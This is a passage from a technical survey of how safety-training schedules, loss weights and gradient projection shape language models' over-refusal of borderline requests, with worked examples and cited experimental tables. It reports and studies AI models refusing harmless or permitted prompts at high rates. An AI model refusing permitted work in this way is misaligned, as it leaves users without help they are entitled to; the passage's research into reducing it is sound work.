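*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) describes the same contrast in general terms. Fixed weights on the two kinds of error determine the threshold in advance, but if one kind of error is limited instead, the threshold depends on the distribution of the data. The paper's limit applies to the error rate within one class, which here would be the share of harmful requests that the model answers. In the first mix, a limit of 5% of all requests equals 27% of harmful ones. If the developer had written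 the limit as 27% of harmful requests, the model could answer the whole middle group in the second mix.

Another weakness of limiting harmful answers as a share of all requests is that adding harmless requests loosens the limit. If the developer doubles the number of requests by adding recipes and other harmless prompts, refusing the first group alone brings harmful answers down to 4.75%, and the model can answer the whole middle group. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of ordinary and safety-related prompts at the start of each round of Safe RLHF. Their limit was on average cost, which also depends on the mix, so the same limit could imply a different threshold in each round.

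Feng and colleagues add that a model that exactly meets a limit on sample data may well exceed it on new data. As a remedy, they describe setting the threshold from ranked scores with a safety margin. Suppose a developer sets the threshold just low enough to refuse all of 59 randomly chosen harmful requests held out from training. The chance that the model would answer more than 5% of such requests is then slightly below 5%.

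There is only one limit, so only one group, the middle one, is partly refused. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a broad class of decision problems with one limit has an optimal policy that picks at random between two fixed policies that differ in only one situation. Here one policy refuses the first group and the other refuses the first two, and the best mixture uses the second policy 75% of the time.

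Training might not settle on that mixture. If the objective counts refused permitted requests and harmful answers, the right multiplier is 7/3, the ratio of permitted to harmful requests in the middle group. Just below this value, the best policy is to answer the whole group, and just above it, the best policy is to refuse the whole group. Harmful answers could therefore swing between 9.5% and 3.5% and average 5% over the run, even though no single version of the model is close to 5%. A KL penalty would smooth these jumps.

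A fixed weight can also meet the limit in the first mix. With log loss and sampled responses, setting ρ to about 4.7 reduces harmful answers to 5%, but the model refuses 29% of permitted requests, about twice as many as under the constraint. The difference comes from the choice of loss, because log loss also makes the model refuse a fifth of the low-risk group. If the developer had put the constraint on the log loss, the solution would have been the same as for one of the weighted sums.

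In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use "safety compensation" to describe how very safe responses can offset unsafe ones in an average. They started from a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer. Their method counts only the costs of unsafe responses, so safe ones can't offset them, and it reduced the number of unsafe responses.

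Under this stricter rule, the multiplier λ in the three-group model would keep rising for as long as the model gave any harmful answers. Once λ passed 19, the threshold 1/(1 + λ) would fall below 0.05, and the model would do best to refuse all three groups. It could avoid every harmful answer without refusing everything only if it learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within each group.

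### How alternation makes refusal swing

This example of the alternating schedule uses the group with p = 0.3 and a model with one adjustable refusal score, s, which gives a refusal rate of q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With ρ = 1, a suppression step raises s by 0.3η(1 − q), and a capability step lowers it by 0.7ηq. Training on the sum of the two objectives stops changing s when the increase equals the decrease, at a refusal rate of 30%.

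Long blocks make the refusal rate swing, as in the earlier block-length example. Suppose the step size times the number of steps in each block is 10, and the steps are small. A suppression block then raises s + e^s by 3, and a capability block lowers s − e^(−s) by 7. In the resulting cycle, s is about 0.19 after each suppression block and −1.77 after each capability block, so the refusal rate swings between about 55% and 15%. A model that always gives its most probable response would refuse the entire group after each suppression block and answer all of it after each capability block.

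If each group has its own score and trains in the same way, the middle group swings far more than the others.

| Harmful share | Sum, % refused | After suppression, % | After capability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 93 | 85 |

Cutting the step size or the block length tenfold narrows the middle group's range to 28–32%, so alternating in short blocks gives nearly the same threshold as summing the objectives. Making the blocks ten times longer widens the range to 2–96%. A phased schedule that ends with a long stage on one objective behaves like the last of these long blocks. If it ends instead with a long stage at constant weights, it settles at the threshold for those weights.

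### Projection needs a feature that separates the requests

With a single shared score, the suppression and capability gradients are two numbers with opposite signs, so one-sided projection that protects safety deletes the whole capability gradient. The permitted requests then have no influence, however many the developer includes. The middle group's refusal rate rises from 30% to 66% when the step size times the number of steps reaches 10, and to 96% when it reaches 100.

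Projection can help if the model has a feature that differs between harmful and permitted requests. Let the score again be b + wx, but with x = f for harmful requests and x = −f for permitted ones, so a small f means a small difference. Projection then keeps a fraction 2f/(1 + f²) of the capability gradient's length. This fraction is zero when f = 0, 20% when f = 0.1, 80% when f = 0.5 and 100% when f = 1.

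The part that remains lowers b and raises w in proportions that lower the scores of permitted requests without changing those of harmful ones. The model learns to rely on the difference between the two kinds of request instead of refusing less overall. Training on a weighted sum would also raise w, so the model can learn the feature without projection.

Chen and colleagues remove refusal directions from the gradients of borderline requests and prove a result with a similar condition. To first order, their projected step still makes the helpful answer more likely if some of the gradient lies outside the refusal directions. With one shared score, the whole gradient lies within those directions, so the condition fails.

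They also prove that, under a second condition, projection limits how much the model's preference for refusing a borderline request grows. Within the refusal directions, the gradient for answering must have a larger inner product with the gradient for refusing than with itself. This condition cannot hold with one shared score, because the two gradients then point in opposite directions. In three chat models, however, it held for 69.5% to 76.1% of held-out borderline requests, depending on the model and training epoch, so a single score does not describe how these models handle most such requests. Requests that met the condition more strongly tended to benefit more from projection, although the correlations were only 0.24 to 0.33.

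### Predictions for experiments

Testing these ideas requires separating a change in threshold (c) from a change in the ability to tell requests apart (d′). Gupta and Tanwisuth did this for system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. Across 13 models, c averaged 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, while the prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. For each model, they also drew a curve through all the pairs of refusal rates that share one value of d′. Schedules whose results fall on the same curve would differ mainly in their thresholds.

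Training can also move a threshold without much effect on anything else the model has learned about the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether models recognise when a situation calls for a tool, which is a different decision from refusal. They shifted a model's internal activations to make it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the shifted version. In four models, this moved the threshold without significantly changing the ability to distinguish situations that called for a tool from those that didn't. Training on correct answers improved that ability and also moved the threshold.

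Dong and colleagues warn that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. In the three-group model, with ρ = 1 and behaviour within each group unchanged, changing the mix from 10%, 20% and 70% to 20%, 10% and 70% raises d′ from 1.37 to 1.85 and lowers c from 0.58 to 0.38. Researchers should therefore compare schedules on the same test requests.

The simple model leads to these predictions:

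- Changing a fixed weight should affect borderline requests most and leave the ranking of requests by refusal probability nearly unchanged. If the model can fit its training data perfectly, the effect should fade over many epochs.
- Under a limit on harmful answers as a share of all requests, adding plainly harmless prompts to training should make the model answer more borderline requests. With a fixed weight per example, it should not.
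- With long alternating blocks, a model saved after a suppression block should refuse many more borderline requests than one saved after a capability block. The gap should be small for plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, and should shrink with shorter blocks or a lower learning rate.
- Projection that protects safety should reduce over-refusal most where the model already represents borderline and harmful requests differently. Where it does not, refusals of borderline requests should keep rising as training continues.

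## What experiments show about borderline requests

No published study seems to have varied only the schedule and tracked refusals of borderline requests throughout training. Most experiments changed the examples, the loss or the gradients, and tested only the finished model. They give good evidence of how refusal spreads to harmless requests and how much some remedies help, but any conclusions about schedules have to be inferred.

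### Harmless wording that becomes a cue for refusal

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless content. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, asking for help and talking about making a video are both harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, suspected that safety training also links refusal to these harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers.

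To create borderline requests, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally. GPT-4o then reworded the results to resemble the originals less and less. The table shows how often a version of Llama-3-8B with little safety training refused these requests before and after fine-tuning. The suppression objective had weight α, and ordinary instructions had weight 1 − α.

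| Harmless request | Before, % refused | α = 1, % | α = 0.2, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Reworded, same details | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything in the table. Adding ordinary instructions helped most with requests least like the training data. The two columns differ in data as well as weight, because a run with α = 1 uses no ordinary instructions.

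Xue and colleagues also compared the internal representations of everyday questions. The questions that a fine-tuned model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This correlation supports their explanation but doesn't show that similarity caused the refusals.

### How harmful examples affect borderline requests

Gradients help explain this in more detail. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful requests were closer to the gradient for refusing a borderline request than to the gradient for answering it. The gradients of harmful requests also resembled one another. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions accounted for 78% of their total squared length.

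Refusals are repetitive, which could explain this concentration on its own. To check, Chen and colleagues paired harmless requests with the same refusals and found a concentration of 57%, compared with 29% for helpful answers. Repetitive responses therefore explain part of the concentration, but the harmful requests contribute too.

Their main proposition concerns the refusal margin of a borderline request:

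m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

Let g_ref and g_ans be the gradients for refusing and answering the borderline request, and g_harm the average gradient of the harmful requests. A small training step on the harmful requests changes the margin by about

η⟨g_ref − g_ans, g_harm⟩ = η(A + R)

where A is the part of the inner product that lies within the ten refusal directions and R is the rest. If A is greater than the absolute value of R, the step makes the model lean further towards refusing the borderline request.

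For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the first is the only refusal direction. Let g_harm = (4, 1), g_ref = (2, 1) and g_ans = (0.5, 2). Then A is 6 and R is −1. The step lowers the loss for refusing by 9η and the loss for answering by 4η. Both responses become more likely, and the margin rises by 5η.

Chen and colleagues tested how often the proposition's condition holds, checking 200 held-out borderline requests after each of five epochs in three chat models. It held for 70% to 84% of the requests. The proposition is a first-order calculation, and the changes in the margin it predicted were only weakly related to the actual ones, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37. It is therefore a poor guide to which requests will be worst affected.

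The proposition also describes a step on harmful requests alone. Such a step pulls the model towards refusal, but other examples in the training mixture can outweigh that pull. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mixture that included borderline requests with helpful answers, the average margin on held-out borderline requests fell from 0.215 to −0.093. They don't claim that this pull is the only cause of over-refusal.

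The model also seems to have some of the information it needs to avoid the mistake. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from borderline requests using the representations at different layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Given one request of each kind, the layer 13 classifier ranked the harmful one higher 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 68% by layer 29, near the end of the network.

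### Projection and separation in GOAL

Chen and colleagues designed their method, GOAL, to address both problems. Its training data consist of 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests and 100 borderline requests with helpful answers. Before training, GOAL extracts the ten refusal directions from the harmful gradients. During training, it leaves the harmful and ordinary gradients unchanged but removes the part of each borderline gradient that lies in those ten directions.

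In the two-parameter example, projection removes the refusal component of the gradient for answering, changing g_ans from (0.5, 2) to (0, 2). A step along the original gradient lowers the refusal margin by 1.25η, while a step along the projected one lowers it by 2η, because the removed component makes refusal more likely. The projected step reduces the loss for answering slightly less, by 4η instead of 4.25η. Projection doesn't change the effect of the harmful examples, which still raise the margin by 5η.

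GOAL's other component is a contrastive loss with a fixed weight of 0.1. It compares the final-layer representation of each harmful or borderline request with up to 64 stored examples of each kind. The loss pushes the cosine similarity above 0.75 for requests of the same kind and below 0.25 for requests of different kinds. Neither the loss weights nor the data mixture changes during training, so GOAL is a blended objective with corrected gradients and does not test a schedule.

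The table gives average compliance on five sets of borderline requests, then the share of safe responses to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

| Model | Original, % | Ordinary fine-tuning, % | Projection only, % | GOAL, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 71.7 / 90 | 76.0 / 96 | 82.8 / 96 | 85.7 / 97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9 / 96 | 85.5 / 96 | 87.4 / 95 | 90.9 / 96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.0 / 96 | 84.0 / 97 | 86.8 / 97 | 89.7 / 97 |

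On the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples raised compliance by about 24 points, and GOAL added another 5 or 6. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning added 4 points and GOAL another 10. The newer Qwen3-8B had less room to improve. It complied with 92.7% of borderline requests before fine-tuning, 93.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.3% after GOAL.

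Compliance rates overstate how helpful the models became. Three people reviewed answers to 200 borderline requests from the Llama-2-7B models. They counted 21.5% as refusals after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.0% after GOAL. Responses that were both helpful and correct made up 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.0% after GOAL, so about one in seven GOAL responses was neither a refusal nor a good answer.

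The choice of layers also had a large effect. GOAL normally trains only layers 12 to 22 of Llama-2-7B. It reached 81.3% compliance when applied to layers 1 to 11 and 76.6% when applied to layers 23 to 32, both below the 85.5% that ordinary fine-tuning achieved on the middle layers.

### Reweighting compared with projection

A simpler remedy is to give the harmful examples less weight. Chen and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared it with three kinds of projection, all without the contrastive loss. The d′ values in the next table are calculated from its first two columns, counting every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal.

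| Training | Borderline compliance, % | Safe responses, four harmful sets, % | Safe responses, JailbreakBench, % | d′ (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful weight 1 | 85.5 | 97.9 | 96 | 3.1 |
| Harmful weight 0.75 | 86.9 | 93.6 | 91 | 2.6 |
| Harmful weight 0.5 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 86 | 2.3 |
| PCGrad | 85.2 | 97.7 | 96 | 3.0 |
| Projection, average harmful gradient | 86.2 | 98.1 | 95 | 3.2 |
| Projection, ten directions | 87.4 | 98.1 | 95 | 3.2 |

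Halving the weight on harmful examples raised compliance on four of the five borderline sets and left XSTest unchanged. Average compliance rose by only 2 points, while safety fell by 10 points on both measures. Projection against ten directions gave the same average compliance with almost no loss of safety.

Contrary to the threshold model's prediction, responses to harmful requests changed more than responses to borderline ones, and d′ fell. This is possibly because the test requests differ from the 200 harmful requests used in training, and weaker training on those 200 generalised less well to unfamiliar ones. The experiment didn't test this explanation, or the effect of raising the weight on borderline examples alone, which would be a more natural way to reduce over-refusal without weakening safety training.

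PCGrad and the ten-direction projection were almost equally safe. Their compliance scores differed most on OR-Bench-Hard, the hardest borderline set, where PCGrad scored 67.0% and the ten-direction projection 72.0%. They scored 89.3% and 92.0% on XSTest, and were about one point apart on PHTest, OKTest and CoCoNot. PCGrad's average was slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues point out that PCGrad acts only when the gradients of whole objectives have a negative inner product, whereas harmful and borderline gradients tend to be similar. They don't report how often PCGrad acted.

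One of their controls casts some doubt on the smaller gains. Removing ten random directions lowered average compliance from 85.5% to 81.1%, which they interpret as evidence that projection must use the right directions. But the model had more than a million trainable parameters, so ten random directions should contain almost none of the gradient, and the result should have matched ordinary fine-tuning. The unexplained 4-point drop is twice the gain from the real projection on this model and much larger than the variation between random seeds, which was below one point on each set. Some other difference between the runs may have caused it. Projection's 7-point gain on Gemma is harder to attribute to such a difference.

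Adam did little to undo the projection. After it rescaled the projected gradients, their component in the ten refusal directions was only about 4% of their length. The method also needed only about two minutes of preparation for a training run of nine and a half minutes.

### Forgetting a class without losing its neighbours

Experiments on image classifiers show more clearly how an average can hide damage near a boundary. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to sort the 100 kinds of image in CIFAR-100 into 20 broad groups, then made it stop recognising aquarium fish as fish. It still had to recognise the other four kinds of fish, which correspond to borderline requests. The experiment tested unlearning rather than refusal, and its goal was to make the network forget as completely as possible.

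The first of the method's two stages raises the loss on aquarium fish for one epoch, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the loss on the 95 unrelated kinds of image at its original level. Accuracy on the training images fell to zero for aquarium fish and stayed at 100% for unrelated images, but it fell from 100% to 0.1% for the other fish. Because those are only four of the 99 retained kinds, average accuracy on retained data would still have been about 96%.

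The second stage trains on the other fish for six epochs. It removes any component of their gradient that lies along the gradients of the forget loss or the loss on unrelated images. With ordinary projection, accuracy on the other fish recovered, but the network also began to recognise aquarium fish again. It classified 18.9% of the training images and 14.3% of new ones as fish, although the average loss on the forgotten images had hardly changed.

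The average loss can stay the same while the individual losses spread out. Suppose four forgotten images each have a loss of 8, so the network gets them all wrong. If training changes the losses to 0.1, 8, 10 and 13.9, the average is still 8, but the network now recognises the first image. Images that closely resemble the other fish become recognisable again, but the average doesn't show this because losses on the rest are higher.

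To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the losses from before the second stage and the current losses, pair them in order and average the squared differences. The result is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂². They then project against the gradient of

(1 − α)·(average forget loss) + α·W₂²

instead of the gradient of the average alone. In the four-image example, W₂² is about 25. With α = 0.5, the combined quantity rises from 4 to about 17, so projection now resists the change. The penalty has no slope at the start of the second stage, because the two distributions are identical then, and takes effect only once the losses begin to spread.

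There is also a proven limit on the network's accuracy on forgotten images. If every forgotten image starts the second stage with a loss of at least m and the combined quantity stays constant, then with α = 0.5 and n groups, this accuracy is at most 1/(m − ln n)², which is 4% for 20 groups and m = 8.

The next table gives accuracy on new images. SCRUB is the earlier method that alternates between forgetting and retaining.

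| Classifier | Aquarium fish, % | Other fish, % | Unrelated images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| SCRUB | 7.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| Constraint on all retained data | 5.0 | 72.8 | 84.1 |
| Two stages with penalty | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

(The paper's table swaps the labels of its two constrained versions, as its text makes clear.)

The penalty reduced accuracy on the other fish by about 9 points, from 87.0% with ordinary projection. The results also weaken the case for separate stages. When the first-stage constraint covered all the retained data, the network forgot nearly as much, kept more accuracy on unrelated images and lost about 5 points on the other fish, though that loss varied by about 3 points between runs. This version apparently had no second stage, so it also trained for less time.

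The two-stage method's advantage over alternation depended on the network. With a vision transformer, SCRUB scored 3.0%, 89.6% and 94.7% on the same three groups of images, while the two-stage method scored 0.7%, 89.5% and 93.2%.

A text experiment by Cheng and colleagues is closer to refusal. They trained a toxicity classifier on data that labelled every comment about LGBTQ people as normal, including toxic ones. They then tried to make it recognize the toxic comments without flagging harmless comments about the same people. After the correction, the classifier accepted 14.3% of new toxic comments, down from 78.1%, but flagged 14.1% of harmless ones, up from 4.5%. On the training data, a classifier retrained without the mislabelled comments did better on both measures.

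The same hidden redistribution could happen in refusal training. A constraint or projection based on the average loss on harmful requests might let a model comply with those that most resemble permitted requests, as long as it refused the others more firmly. Nobody seems to have tested this in a language model, though a developer could check by comparing the loss across individual harmful requests.

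### Changing the training examples

Changing the training data can greatly change which requests a model refuses, even when the training schedule stays the same. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. On Llama-3-8B, refusals of everyday questions fell from 57.2% to 21.1%, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. The success rate of attacks rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 2.1% on another.

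The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model trained with ordinary instructions also refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems. Other researchers have mixed ordinary instructions with refusals without getting a result like this, so the training settings may have been poor. A better-controlled test varied how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful training requests. As the resemblance decreased, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, then to 60.3%.

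Training on harder harmful examples can make a model refuse more harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial harmful prompts cut successful attacks on one test from 11.5% to 2–3%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks from about 21% to 74–84%. In a control run meant to show the side effects of fine-tuning itself, these refusals rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

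Harmless examples close to the boundary seem particularly useful. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) turns each harmful prompt into a pair of related prompts and finds that training on these pairs mainly reduces false refusals on similar held-out pairs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), preference training on prompts near the model's boundary reduced over-refusal more than training on random prompts from the same collection.

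The wording of the training responses also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on refusal statements, rationales alone, and both together. Models trained only on rationales had the fewest false refusals, whether the safety data contained 256 examples or 2,048.

These effects complicate comparisons of schedules. An alternating run that includes more borderline examples than a blended run could produce less over-refusal for that reason alone.

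### Changing the loss

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to models with no chat training yet: ordinary fine-tuning on example responses; fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe; and ORPO, which also trains the model to prefer a good response to a bad one. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused, then the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several kinds of jailbreak.

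| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, % | With reasoning, % | ORPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 / 34.3 | 42.8 / 6.7 | 34.4 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.0 / 31.0 | 0.8 / 7.9 | 31.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 / 7.4 | 24.0 / 4.3 | 32.0 / 3.8 |

Both alternatives reduced over-refusal and successful attacks in every model. Changing only the refusal threshold would have improved one measure and worsened the other, so these models had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

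It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the loss. Adding reasoning changes the training responses but not the loss formula. ORPO needs a good and a bad response to each prompt, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues also detected refusals on XSTest by searching for set phrases, which may work less well on responses that contain reasoning.

They then compared the models internally by calculating a refusal direction for each one, which is the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. In all three families, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. But on Llama and Qwen, the ORPO model's over-refusal rate was closer to that of the model trained with reasoning than to that of the model trained with ordinary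 fine-tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activity between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, to see which components affected refusal. In Gemma, after either ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, all the components they tested promoted refusal to a similar degree. The researchers suggest this even pattern explains why both Gemma models refused so many safe prompts. But Llama refused even more safe prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, although its pattern was much less even and one attention head strongly suppressed refusal. The swaps provide causal evidence about individual components, but the link between an even pattern and over-refusal is a hypothesis.

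### Following refusals through training

A few studies have tracked refusals during training, though not to compare schedules. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for safety and tracked how likely it was to refuse one harmful, one borderline and one ordinary prompt. The probability of refusal reached about 10% even for the ordinary prompt in the early and middle parts of training.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) came closest to testing schedules. They fine-tuned five models and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. When the training data contained only refusals, three models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two by step 30. An alternating schedule with blocks of a few dozen refusal-only steps could therefore cause large swings in how often a model refuses harmless prompts,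 at least at the learning rates they used.

When ordinary examples were mixed in, over-refusal sometimes decreased as training continued. The model ALLaM, trained on a mixture with 30% refusals, refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at step 50 and 19.5% at step 200, while still refusing more than 92% of harmful ones. A comparison that stopped at step 50 would have missed this decrease.

Zbib and colleagues also varied the share of refusals. For ALLaM, reducing it from 30% to 5% lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 28.1% to 17.7% and refusals of harmful ones from 94.7% to 92.4%. This corresponds to a small rise in d′, from about 2.2 to 2.4, and a larger rise in c, from about −0.5 to −0.25. The threshold therefore accounts for most of the change, as the simple model predicts for a fixed weight. However, the runs did not all have the same amount of training, which may explain part of the change.

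Zbib and colleagues also intended to test the order of the data, with files that put harmless examples first, put refusals first, interleaved the two or mixed them at random. But the training software reshuffled the data by default, so the files did not determine the order that the models saw. The randomly mixed files did best in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The researchers rightly report this as a null result, and it doesn't show whether a real difference in order would matter.

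After preference training, a Llama model with a harmless-first file refused 29.5% of harmless prompts, while one with a harmful-first file refused 74.8%. This single comparison is weak evidence that order matters, because the researchers did not control the order in which the model saw the examples and ran each version only once.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two training orders, but both stages teach refusal. One stage trains a model to decline questions it can't answer, and the other trains it to refuse harmful requests. Models that had safety training first lost much of their general ability and answered fewer knowledge questions correctly. Models trained in the reverse order kept their general ability and accuracy, and still learned both kinds of refusal. This is evidence that order can affect how broadly a model refuses, though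 the comparison was a step in choosing models for a different experiment and didn't focus on borderline requests.

The DualOptim+ experiment on Llama-3-8B compared blending with alternation in refusal training, but its over-refusal rates are only for the model before and after training. They don't show whether over-refusal rose and fell between the suppression and capability steps.
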